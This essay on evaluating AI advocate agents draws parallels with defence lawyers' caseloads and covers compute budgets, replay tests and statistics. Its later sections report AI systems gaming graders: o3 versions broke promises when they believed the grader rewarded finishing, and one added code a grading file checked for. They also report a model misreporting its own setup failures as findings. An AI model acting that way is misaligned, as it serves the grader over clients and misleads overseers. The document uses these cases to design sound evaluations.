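The panel put far more thought into these estimates than went into the old limit, but they are still opinions, and defence lawyers have an interest in lower caseloads. The panel didn't measure whether clients do better when a lawyer spends 57 hours instead of 40. But the gap between 14 hours and 57 is so wide that the old limit would be hard to defend even if the panel had overestimated by half.

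In June 2025, the Washington State Supreme Court replaced its annual limits of 150 felonies or 300 misdemeanours with 47 felony "credits" or 120 misdemeanour credits, effective from January 2026. Serious cases count for more than one credit. *In the Matter of the Standards for Indigent Defense* (Washington Supreme Court, 2025) phases in the change by requiring each year's cut to be at least a tenth of the difference, or 10.3 felony credits. A county that made only the minimum cuts would take ten years to reach 47. The Washington Supreme Court (2026) also limited family defence lawyers to 45 clients or 60 open cases from July 2026.

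Counties pay most of the cost, and their association, WSAC, objects to the new limits in *Unfunded Mandate Threatens to Decimate Public Safety and Local Budgets*. The Herald reported that Snohomish County could cover the cost in 2026 but was unsure about 2027. The objection has some force. If a county can't hire enough lawyers to meet the limits, clients who have a lawyer get more of her time while others wait for one.

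In Massachusetts, private lawyers handle most appointed cases, and in 2025 many stopped accepting new ones because the state paid only $65 an hour in the lower courts. Lawmakers agreed to raise the rate to $75 that August and $85 a year later, and to spend $40 million on 320 more public defenders, according to Axios' *Mass. lawmakers announce deal to raise bar advocates' pay* (2025). GBH's *Many private attorneys in Mass. are still refusing new defense cases* (2025) gives rates that were still higher in nearby states, at $112 to $142 in Rhode Island and $158 in Maine. Courts eventually dismissed 1,689 cases and released 213 people on bail because the defendants had no lawyer.

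In June 2026, Massachusetts's inspector general criticised the state's public defence agency for, among other things, giving its staff lawyers fewer cases than several other states did. The agency replied that caseload numbers alone do not show whether clients get effective representation, according to WBUR's *Mass. inspector general reports public defender system is 'broken'* (2026). The agency is right, because a light caseload gives lawyers time to do good work but does not show that they did it. A very heavy caseload is more informative, because a lawyer with 57 hours of work and 14 hours to do it in cannot finish it.

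### The same three causes in AI services

A company that charges $20 a month for an AI advocate collects the same fee whether the agent uses 50 cents' worth of computing on a case or $5. If it handles 10,000 cases a month, the cheaper version saves it $45,000. Claimable likewise charges about $50 an appeal however much work its model does. This doesn't show that Claimable skimps, and it could lose customers if its success rate fell. But clients who can't tell a careful appeal from a sloppy one put little pressure on any company to pay for the careful one. Charging by the amount of computation would reverse the incentive, as hourly pay does for lawyers, and reward companies whose agents run pointless searches.

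Companies can save money in several ways, and each resembles one of the three causes.

| Cause | Lawyers | AI advocates | Remedy for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker advocates get the case | Good lawyers refuse low fees | A router sends the case to a cheaper model | Use a stronger model |
| The same advocate does less | A flat fee leaves extra hours unpaid | Training rewarded finishing | Change what training rewards |
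| Too little time for each case | 150 felonies a year | A low limit on tokens or tool calls | Raise the limit |

A router is a program that chooses which model handles each request. Using one to save money is sensible if it can identify hard cases, but some hard cases look easy at first. Ben's refusal letter cites a standard exclusion, so a router might send his case to a small model that writes a standard reply and misses the exception.

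Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and a tool call is a single action, such as running a search or opening a document. A 3,000-page medical record contains roughly two million tokens. An agent limited to 200,000 tokens can read at most a tenth of that record, however capable the model is.

Training can produce minimal work even when the budget is generous. Developers often train agents by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well. If the score depends only on whether the agent submitted a well-written appeal, an attempt that skipped the doctor's note scores as well as one that used it. If the developer also deducts points for long runs, the attempt that skipped the note scores better. After enough training, the agent may stop early even when it has budget left, and raising the budget won't help.

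### What a larger computing budget buys

Agents often do better with more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested seven models on long simulated attacks against computer networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Like a difficult appeal, such attacks require the agent to explore and to try again after hitting dead ends.

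Some models stop reasoning before they have got the most out of their computing budget. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish reasoning, which made it continue. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57%. The contest has only 30 questions, so the gain is two more correct answers, which could be luck.

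A higher budget limit may achieve nothing by itself. Liu, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that simply allowing web-search agents more tool calls did not improve their results. The agents did better when a small add-on continually showed them how much of the budget remained. Similarly, a lawyer who is given more time for a case may not use it.

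More computation can even do harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele, Chen et al., 2025) tested models on simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details and found that some became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Medical records also contain many irrelevant details, so the same could happen in an appeal.

All four experiments used tasks with answers that a computer can check, and none involved an opponent who wanted the agent to fail. They show that budget can matter a great deal, but an evaluator can't use them to work out how many tokens an insurance appeal needs. She has to measure that on the kind of case the agent will handle.

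### A resource check before the review

The check begins with an estimate of what competent work requires. The evaluator can take 20 typical cases, run a strong agent on them with generous limits, and have experienced practitioners confirm which of the results are adequate. The logs of the adequate ones show roughly how much reading, searching and checking the job takes. For one invented appeal, the estimate might look like this:

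| Task | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Read a 300-page medical record | 200,000 |
| Read a 90-page policy | 60,000 |
| Find and read the relevant studies | 100,000 |
| Write the letter and check each claim | 40,000 |
| Total | 400,000 |

She then finds out the token limit for ordinary clients. If it is 150,000, the agent can't finish reading the medical record. Searching the record for key words might be enough, and is legitimate if it reliably finds the important pages, so the developer should have a chance to show that it does. If the developer can't, the evaluator can declare the agent inadequate for such cases without grading any letters. This test is stricter than *Cronic*, in which the Supreme Court declined to presume harm though an inexperienced lawyer had only 25 days to prepare a complex fraud case.

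The evaluator should check how much computing the agent actually uses as well as its limits, because it may use far less than it is allowed. She should ask for the distribution of tokens and tool calls across real cases, since an average can hide the cases where the agent did little. An agent that uses about 50,000 tokens on every case, whether the record has ten pages or 1,000, is probably not reading the long records. She should also ask how often runs ended because they hit a limit, and how often the agent closed a case without opening the main documents. Cases closed that way are the nearest equivalent of North Carolina's cases that ended on the day lawyer and client first met.

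The Philadelphia example raises further questions about an AI agent. Can the agent get a specialist's letter or a paid medical article, and who approves the expense? Does a second model or a person test its theory of the case before the appeal letter goes out? Who chose the agent, and do they benefit from quick, quiet cases? An insurer that gave its customers a free appeals agent would be in much the same position as a Philadelphia judge who appointed the defence lawyer and paid him out of the court's budget.

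The developer should also disclose which model handled each case, what its training rewarded, and whether computing limits tighten at busy times. Some developers will refuse to describe their training, but the evaluator can still test for its effects by raising the limit on a few cases. If the agent reads no more than before, the limit was not restricting how much it read.

Passing the check means only that the agent had the means to do adequate work. An agent can read all 400,000 tokens and still misunderstand the policy. And as South Carolina's lawyers showed, an advocate who cuts back sharply may do no measurable harm. An agent that passes file review should therefore not fail for using few tokens.

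### Where the comparison with lawyers fails

A model has no income, so fees can't motivate or discourage it. The financial pressure acts on the company that trains it and sets its limits. This makes the problem easier to fix in one respect, because a company that is willing to pay can raise the token limit for every client in an afternoon, while Washington's counties may need ten years to find enough lawyers. But the company can lower the limit just as quickly without telling anyone, so the evaluator needs to repeat the check at unannounced times.

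A model doesn't get tired, so it can handle its 150th case of the day as carefully as its first, and thousands of copies can work at once. A limit on the number of cases would therefore protect nobody as long as each case gets enough computation.

Clients represented by an AI agent also lose the protection of some lawyers' willingness to work for little or no pay. One Philadelphia lawyer loved murder trials so much that he would have done them "for next to nothing", and others presumably worked unpaid hours because a client's life was at stake. An agent stops when it reaches its token limit, even if the next page of the record would have won the case.

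People who supervise the agent also face fatigue and heavy caseloads. An employee who approves 200 appeal letters in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to read the letter, let alone the medical record behind it. A company that advertises human review should therefore report how many cases each reviewer handles and how often they change or reject the agent's work.

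## Replaying the same case with different AI advocates

When an AI advocate loses a case, an evaluator can replay the case with the same client and opponent but give the advocate more compute or use a different model. No court can do this with human lawyers, because everyone would remember the first hearing, but a simulated opponent can start each replay without any memory of earlier ones.

Replaying a case estimates how much a better advocate would have improved the client's chances, which judges applying *Strickland*'s prejudice test have to guess. Suppose an evaluator runs Ben's appeal 100 times with the advocate he had, who wins 5 times, and 100 times with a careful one, who wins 20. If the simulated insurer decides as the real one would, the careful advocate would have raised Ben's chances by about 15 percentage points, give or take nine. The evaluator would have learned very little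 from one run with each advocate, because the chance that both would lose is about three in four.

Replays also need fewer cases than live random assignment. With an even mix of patients like Ana and Ben, a live trial needed about 300 cases per group to tell careful work from sloppy work. In a replay both advocates handle every case, so neither benefits from getting more patients like Ana. For each case, the evaluator subtracts one advocate's result from the other's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The number of cases she needs is then roughly

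*n* = 8*v*/*d*²

where *v* is the variance of those differences and *d* is the gap she wants to detect. For this mix *v* is about 0.16 and *d* is 0.115, so fewer than 100 cases are enough, compared with 600 in the live trial.

### One set of belongings in four markets

Anthropic's Project Deal came close to a replay with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco volunteered to let the company's language model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. Each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they would accept and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

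The same 69 people took part in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants did not learn how the markets differed until they had filled in a survey about the results. They then exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The other three markets were run only for the study.

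Anthropic used several methods to estimate the advantage of having an Opus agent. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
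| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Client's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price differences were more than a tenth of that. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

The price estimates use all 782 deals in the four markets and compare prices for the same item. Simple averages would have exaggerated the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect for the same item, perhaps because the two kinds of buyer bought different things.

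Even the adjusted estimates may be too high, because only items that sold have prices, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. The count of deals avoids this problem because it includes every participant, whatever they traded. But more deals are not always better for the client. For example, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

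Clients rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to show that clients can't tell the models apart, since the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model. Still, an evaluator who relied on this survey would have missed a disadvantage that was visible in the prices.

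Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for this. Participants chose these instructions themselves, so tough and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways. An evaluator could settle the question by replaying each person's market with both kinds of instruction.

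In Project Deal, the other agents changed between markets too, so it was not a strict replay. Someone whose agent ran on Haiku in one market might also have met more Opus buyers there. Random assignment evens this out on average, but the difference between one person's two results may not come from their own agent alone. A stricter design would change one agent and keep the other 68 the same.

Another limit of the experiment is that nobody had much to lose. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. An insurer or a debtor would resist harder. Both models are now old, so the gap between them is a poor guide to the gap between current models. The results also don't show whether either model was adequate, because nobody in the study haggled for themselves. Haiku's clients may have done better than they would have alone,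 and Opus's clients may have done worse.

### What other bargaining experiments measured

Anthropic says its findings on how a model's size affects its negotiating ability are similar to those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a benchmark of agents bargaining in consumer markets. Later experiments show how much a result can depend on the scoring.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated online business for a year, which included bargaining with suppliers. In 12,060 completed negotiations, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811 and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596. A model that accepted each supplier's first quote would score 0.50, and one that pushed every supplier's price down to the supplier's costs would score 1. Opus 4.7 therefore got about three-fifths of the way from no bargaining to the maximum, and Kimi K2.6 about a fifth.

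*E-Commerce Bench* used six types of supplier, which differed in how they behaved. On average, supplier type affected scores much less than the choice of model did (a spread of 0.051 compared with 0.204). But a model's rank could move by as many as 13 places depending on supplier type, so an evaluator who used only one type could easily rank the models wrongly. The scores also leave out the 10.9% of negotiations that a model began and never returned to. An evaluator should count these, because an agent that abandons a negotiation has served its client badly.

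Agents that nearly always reach agreement can still waste much of the possible gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models against each other in supply-chain bargaining. They agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gains from trade, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. After the study deducted losses from delay, the models kept 66.2% of the possible gains, while the rational bargainers would have kept 96.4%. These percentages combine both sides' gains, so an agent that accepted any tolerable first offer would help to produce an excellent figure while its client got very little. A test of an advocate therefore also has to measure the client's share.

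In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) replayed negotiations with and without telling an agent what the other side wanted. Agents given this information described the other side's preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring agents to say what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but it did not make the final agreements more efficient. A practitioner grading the negotiation logs might well have given the agents good marks, but comparing the replays showed that they made little use of the extra information.

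### Choosing the cases and building the other side

General benchmarks are no substitute for replaying the kind of case an agent will handle. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on this work, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmarks.

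To test an insurance appeals agent, the evaluator can start with a random sample of recent closed cases, after getting the clients' consent and removing their names. She restores each file to its state on the day of the refusal. If the agent can search the web, she blocks anything published after that day so that the agent can't find the case's outcome. She also needs to check that the agent isn't relying on a published appeal from its training data, for example by changing the drug, dates and clause numbers in some files. If the agent does much worse on the altered versions, it was probably relying on memorized material.

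One model can play the client, using a script of facts to reveal only when asked. A second can play the insurer's reviewer, which is given the policy, the insurer's guidelines and an instruction to defend the refusal wherever the policy allows. A third model or a person should decide the appeal, seeing only what the two sides submit. If the reviewer model also decided the appeal, it would do so with access to the insurer's private instructions.

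In some cases, the simulated insurer should also drop its original reason for refusing and give a new one, so that the advocate has to rethink its response. Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks, and an advocate with the same habit might write one good letter and then repeat it. A replay that ends after the first letter would not reveal this.

Before the main test, the evaluator should run a few cases and check the logs for mistakes in her own setup. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human evaluator could make the same mistake by giving an advocate less computing power than it has when serving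 ordinary clients.

Language models can respond differently each time, so the result of a single run depends a lot on chance. With five runs per advocate on each case, the earlier comparison of careful and sloppy work would need about 20 cases instead of nearly 100. But both plans take about 200 runs in total, so the repeats save no computing, and 20 cases can't represent much of the variety in 10,000 appeals. The evaluator should usually prefer more cases to more repeats, unless she wants to know what a better advocate could have done for one particular client.

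### Flaws that a competent advocate should find

The evaluator can also plant flaws in the insurer's case or the client's papers, this time to test the advocate rather than the reviewers.

| Planted flaw | What a competent advocate does |
|---|---|
| The refusal quotes last year's policy, and this year's covers the drug | Checks the date and quotes the current clause |
| The insurer relies on a study of a different disease | Opens the study and points out the difference |
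| Page 212 of the medical record shows that the insurer's preferred drug already failed | Finds the entry and cites it |
| The client's account contradicts his medical record | Asks him about it before sending the appeal |

This part of a replay measures adequacy most directly, because it doesn't depend on whether a simulated tribunal is realistic. The evaluator has to choose the flaws fairly, which she can do by first giving the files to several experienced practitioners. Missing a flaw that nearly all of them find is a sign of inadequate work. A flaw that only one in five finds doesn't belong in a minimum standard, because finding it is a sign of excellence.

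Some files should contain no planted flaw. Suppose 30 files have a flaw and 30 don't. One agent finds 27 of the flaws and wrongly alleges errors in two clean files. Another finds 29 but wrongly alleges errors in 18 clean files. The second agent detects slightly more flaws, but insurers would soon stop believing its letters.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since an agent that misses one flaw in ten would still find all 30 about 4% of the time. The evaluator should also record separately whether the agent noticed each flaw and whether it used what it noticed. An agent may mention page 212 in its notes but leave it out of the letter. The agents in the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues similarly failed to act on information they had.

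Average scores can hide such failures. The two leading models in Hong and colleagues' tests met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. The evaluator should therefore report how many cases the agent handled adequately from start to finish, as well as how many flaws it found.

### Comparing results case by case

Imagine that two agents each handle the same 100 cases once.

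| | Second agent wins | Second agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| First agent wins | 50 | 14 |
| First agent loses | 4 | 32 |

The first agent wins 64 of the 100 cases and the second wins 54. If they had handled two separate groups of 100 cases, a gap this large could easily have been luck (p ≈ 0.15). But they handled the same cases, and the 82 in which they got the same result don't show which agent is better. The first agent won 14 of the other 18, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

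The evaluator should read those 18 files first, because they are the most likely to show what one agent did that the other didn't. The evaluator should also look at the 32 cases that both agents lost, since they may have been hopeless or both agents may have missed the same argument. Experienced practitioners can argue a sample of the 100 cases against the same simulated insurer, which would show whether either agent meets the minimum standard. Each practitioner should handle a case only once, because they would remember it the second time.

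### Simulated judges that decide differently from real ones

If the simulated tribunal gives weight to arguments that a real reviewer would ignore, the replay may score the worse agent higher. The evaluator can test the tribunal on past appeals whose results she knows. Matching the overall success rate isn't enough, because the tribunal might grant different appeals from the ones the insurer granted.

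A tribunal can predict past decisions well and still be useless for a replay. Most of the variation in results comes from the strength of the cases, so a model that recognised strong cases and ignored the letters would match the insurer's decisions most of the time, but it would show no difference between any two advocates. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the doctor's note or the key study from a good appeal and see whether the tribunal grants it less often. She can also show the original and altered letters to people who used to decide appeals for insurers and compare their reactions with the tribunal's.

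The tribunal may also favour letters written by its own model. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The tribunal should therefore come from a different developer than any of the advocates. Using several tribunals and having people decide a sample of the cases is safer still. If the agents' ranking depends on which tribunal decides, the evaluator should report the disagreement rather than hide it in an average.

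### Opponents that give in too easily

Any agent looks good against an insurer that gives in easily. The evaluator can measure how easily a simulated insurer gives in by sending it a one-line letter asking it to reconsider, without giving reasons. If that letter succeeds in 40% of cases, an agent that succeeds in 50% has added only ten percentage points. *E-Commerce Bench* used accepting the first quote as a baseline for the same purpose.

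She can make the insurer harder to beat by using a strong model, giving it enough compute to read the whole file, and letting it study the agent's earlier letters. It should also resist prompt injection, because evaluators shouldn't reward that as good advocacy. But an insurer that never gives in would make every advocate look equally bad. The best check is to have experienced practitioners argue against the simulated insurer and see whether they win about as often as they do in real appeals.

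### Arguments that persuade without being good

An advocate can also win by overwhelming the tribunal with claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems changed participants' views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition did. In the fourth, an AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

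The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut the checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

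Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims, which explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their suspicion that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

Those participants were ordinary people without a case file, and an experienced insurance reviewer may be much harder to fool. But a simulated tribunal that reads only the letters is in nearly the same position as the participants. The evaluator should give the tribunal the full record and require it to check each factual claim before deciding. She should also count false claims against the advocate, even when it wins.

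Another useful test is to limit both agents to two pages. If one agent's lead disappears, it came from writing more. That isn't always a fault, since a longer letter may contain more good evidence, so a grader should check what the limit removed. The evaluator can also have the agents switch sides and argue for the insurer in cases where the refusal was plainly wrong. If the more fluent agent often wins those cases too, the evaluator needs a tribunal that is less easily swayed by fluent writing.

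### Advocates that work for the grader

An agent may also work out what the evaluator rewards and pursue that even when it harms its client. If the replay seems to score agents on the money they recover, the agent may refuse a quick settlement that the client badly needs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. They made two copies of a version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

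| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's behaviour changed by 16 percentage points depending on what it believed about the grader, and the late version's changed by 78. These were research versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that clients can use. But developers train many agents by rewarding high scores, and an AI advocate trained this way could also change its behaviour based on what it believes about the grader.

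An easier test is to tell the agent what the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with users because they thought a grader would reward it. An evaluator can run a case twice with the same client wishes, hinting once that the grader favours large awards and once that it favours quick settlements. If the agent's conduct follows the hint, it is putting the grader first, but if its conduct stays the same, it may be loyal to the client or may have recognised the test. A developer can run the stronger version because it can retrain copies of its own model.

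The evaluator should keep the scoring rules out of the agent's reach. One version of o3 added irrelevant code to its answer because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. The evaluator should also score the result against the wishes the client stated at the start, so that an agent can't score well by pursuing a larger award that the client didn't want to wait for.

Finally, she can send some of the same cases through the public service as an ordinary customer would, using invented patients and an insurer's address that she controls. If the agent reads all 300 pages of a medical record in the replay but only 40 when it has no reason to suspect a test, the replay overstates how thoroughly it works for real clients.

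## A worked assessment of an AI agent for benefit appeals

The agency in this example and all its figures are invented. It is a non-profit that helps people whom the state has refused unemployment benefits. Its AI agent handles 4,000 appeals a year. The agent interviews the claimant, collects documents, writes the appeal and prepares the claimant for a telephone hearing. Half of the appeals succeed. The agency's few human caseworkers could take over about 400 of these appeals a year.

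The agency starts with the checks that take the least effort, because they may make the others unnecessary. It writes down its standard and decision rules before looking at any results, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark afterwards.

### The standard and the resource check

The agency adapts the grading sheet for AI logs to the law on unemployment benefits, mainly by adding criteria on missing facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who quit after her employer cut her hourly rate from $35 to $25. In Colorado, her claim depends on whether she objected to the cut and whether it was unreasonable. The second question depends partly on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers. An advocate who doesn't ask her about these things can't write an adequate appeal.

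AI systems often decide claims without asking for missing facts. Afane and colleagues gave four systems claims that lacked important facts, so the right answer was that the claim could not be decided yet. The systems gave that answer only 15% of the time on average. A method that made the AI list the missing facts before deciding was right in 89% of all cases, including those with complete facts. The AI acted as the official in these tests, but an advocate that failed to ask for missing facts could lose the worker's case or make a false statement in her name. The agency therefore fails any file in which the agent did not ask a legally relevant question that the claimant could have answered.

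To decide how many failures to tolerate, the agency looks at how the government grades the officials who hear these appeals. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011) has reviewers score each hearing on 31 criteria, and a hearing passes with at least 85% of the available points. At least 80% of a state's sampled cases must pass, according to the department's filing *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System*. But a hearing can pass even if the official was rated "unsatisfactory" for bias or for not allowing cross-examination. The agency's grading sheet avoids this problem because graders don't add up points, and a single made-up fact fails a file. The agency also sets a stricter limit of 10% inadequate files, because its own caseworkers' files are inadequate at about that rate.

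The resource check shows that the agent's token limit, about $1 worth of tokens per appeal, is enough for roughly four appeals in five. Most of the others involve people who resigned, and in those appeals the agent has to ask more questions and read more of the employer's records. The agency decides to examine resignations separately and to test a higher limit.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

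The agency draws 100 closed files at random and has experienced practitioners grade them without seeing the results. The practitioners judge 12 of the files inadequate. If they never made mistakes, the 95% interval for the share of inadequate files among all 4,000 would run from about 7% to 20%, so the agency could not yet tell whether the agent meets the 10% limit.

Reviewers do make mistakes. Suppose they catch 70% of inadequate files (the detection rate) and wrongly fail 5% of adequate ones (the false-alarm rate). The files they fail are then a mixture of the two kinds:

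observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.11

About 11 in every 100 files are therefore inadequate. The reviewers catch seven or eight of them, miss about three, and wrongly fail four or five adequate files. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here, but often they don't. If only 2% of files were inadequate, the same reviewers would fail about 6%, and if 30% were inadequate, they would fail about 25%.

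Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for inaccurate medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for the failure rates of AI systems.

To estimate the two error rates, the agency needs check files whose quality it already knows. A panel of senior practitioners assembles 40 adequate files and 40 inadequate ones. Inadequate files are scarce, so the panel makes some by planting faults in good files. The reviewers fail 28 of the 40 inadequate files (70%) and 2 of the 40 adequate ones (5%). The agency calculates each rate within one kind of file, so the even split between good and bad files doesn't affect either rate. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. If reviewers catch only 50% of real faults, the corrected rate is 16% instead of 11%.

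The reviewers should not know which files are checks. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that forensic examiners may behave differently when they know they are taking a test, which can make them look more accurate than they are. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its test cases as ordinary casework. The agency can likewise mix the check files into the reviewers' normal pile.

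### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Eighty check files give only rough error rates, which makes the corrected rate less certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for a 95% interval that accounts for this. The agency's interval runs from 0% to about 25%, so reporting only 11% would be misleading.

The same thing happens with real data. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test among pregnant participants in an East African study. Of 225 people, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the researchers who checked the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

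The agency's check files have the same weakness. Most of the agent's files are adequate, so a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected rate. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3%. With two mistakes in 40 files, the agency can't tell whether the false-alarm rate is 5% or 10%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of check files and then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. If the agency graded 400 ordinary files, 200 adequate check files and 40 inadequate ones, and found the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 4% and 18%, which still wouldn't settle the question. Grading those 640 files would take one person about four months at an hour per file.

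The failures are concentrated in resignation cases. Reviewers failed eight of the 20 resignation files and four of the other 80, or 5%, which is exactly the rate that false alarms alone would produce. For resignations, the corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.65, or about 54%. Twenty files is a small sample, but even the low end of the interval is above 20%. The agency had also singled out resignations before the review, so it did not search through many groups for the worst one.

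If the agency later tests a new agent, it needs new check files. Suppose the new agent is inadequate just as often but writes more elegantly, so reviewers catch only 50% of its bad files. They will fail about 10% of its files, and correcting that figure with the old error rates will give 7%, which wrongly suggests an improvement. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with AI graders. For one grader marking biology answers, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one.

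### Two hundred appeals with two budgets

The agency next replays 200 randomly chosen appeals before a simulated tribunal, once with the current $1 budget and once with a $6 budget.

| | Small budget wins | Small budget loses |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget wins | 86 | 30 |
| Large budget loses | 14 | 70 |

The large budget wins 116 appeals (58%) and the small one wins 100 (50%), a gain of eight percentage points. The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the results differ:

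*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)²/(30 + 14) ≈ 5.8

Here *b* is the number of cases won only with the large budget, and *c* is the number won only with the small budget. If the budgets were equally good, each of these 44 cases would be equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*, and *χ*² (chi-squared) would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 5.8 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016. The 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 14 points.

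Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would raise the p-value here to 0.024. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this because it makes the test miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version of the test, which also works for small samples. In 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. For the agency's data, it also gives a p-value of 0.016.

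An agent's results vary from one run to the next, so the 14 appeals that only the small budget won don't show that extra computing harmed those claimants. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34% of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts, it would solve 53% of tasks at least once but only 16% every time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that even two runs with nearly the same overall score can have different results on many individual tasks.

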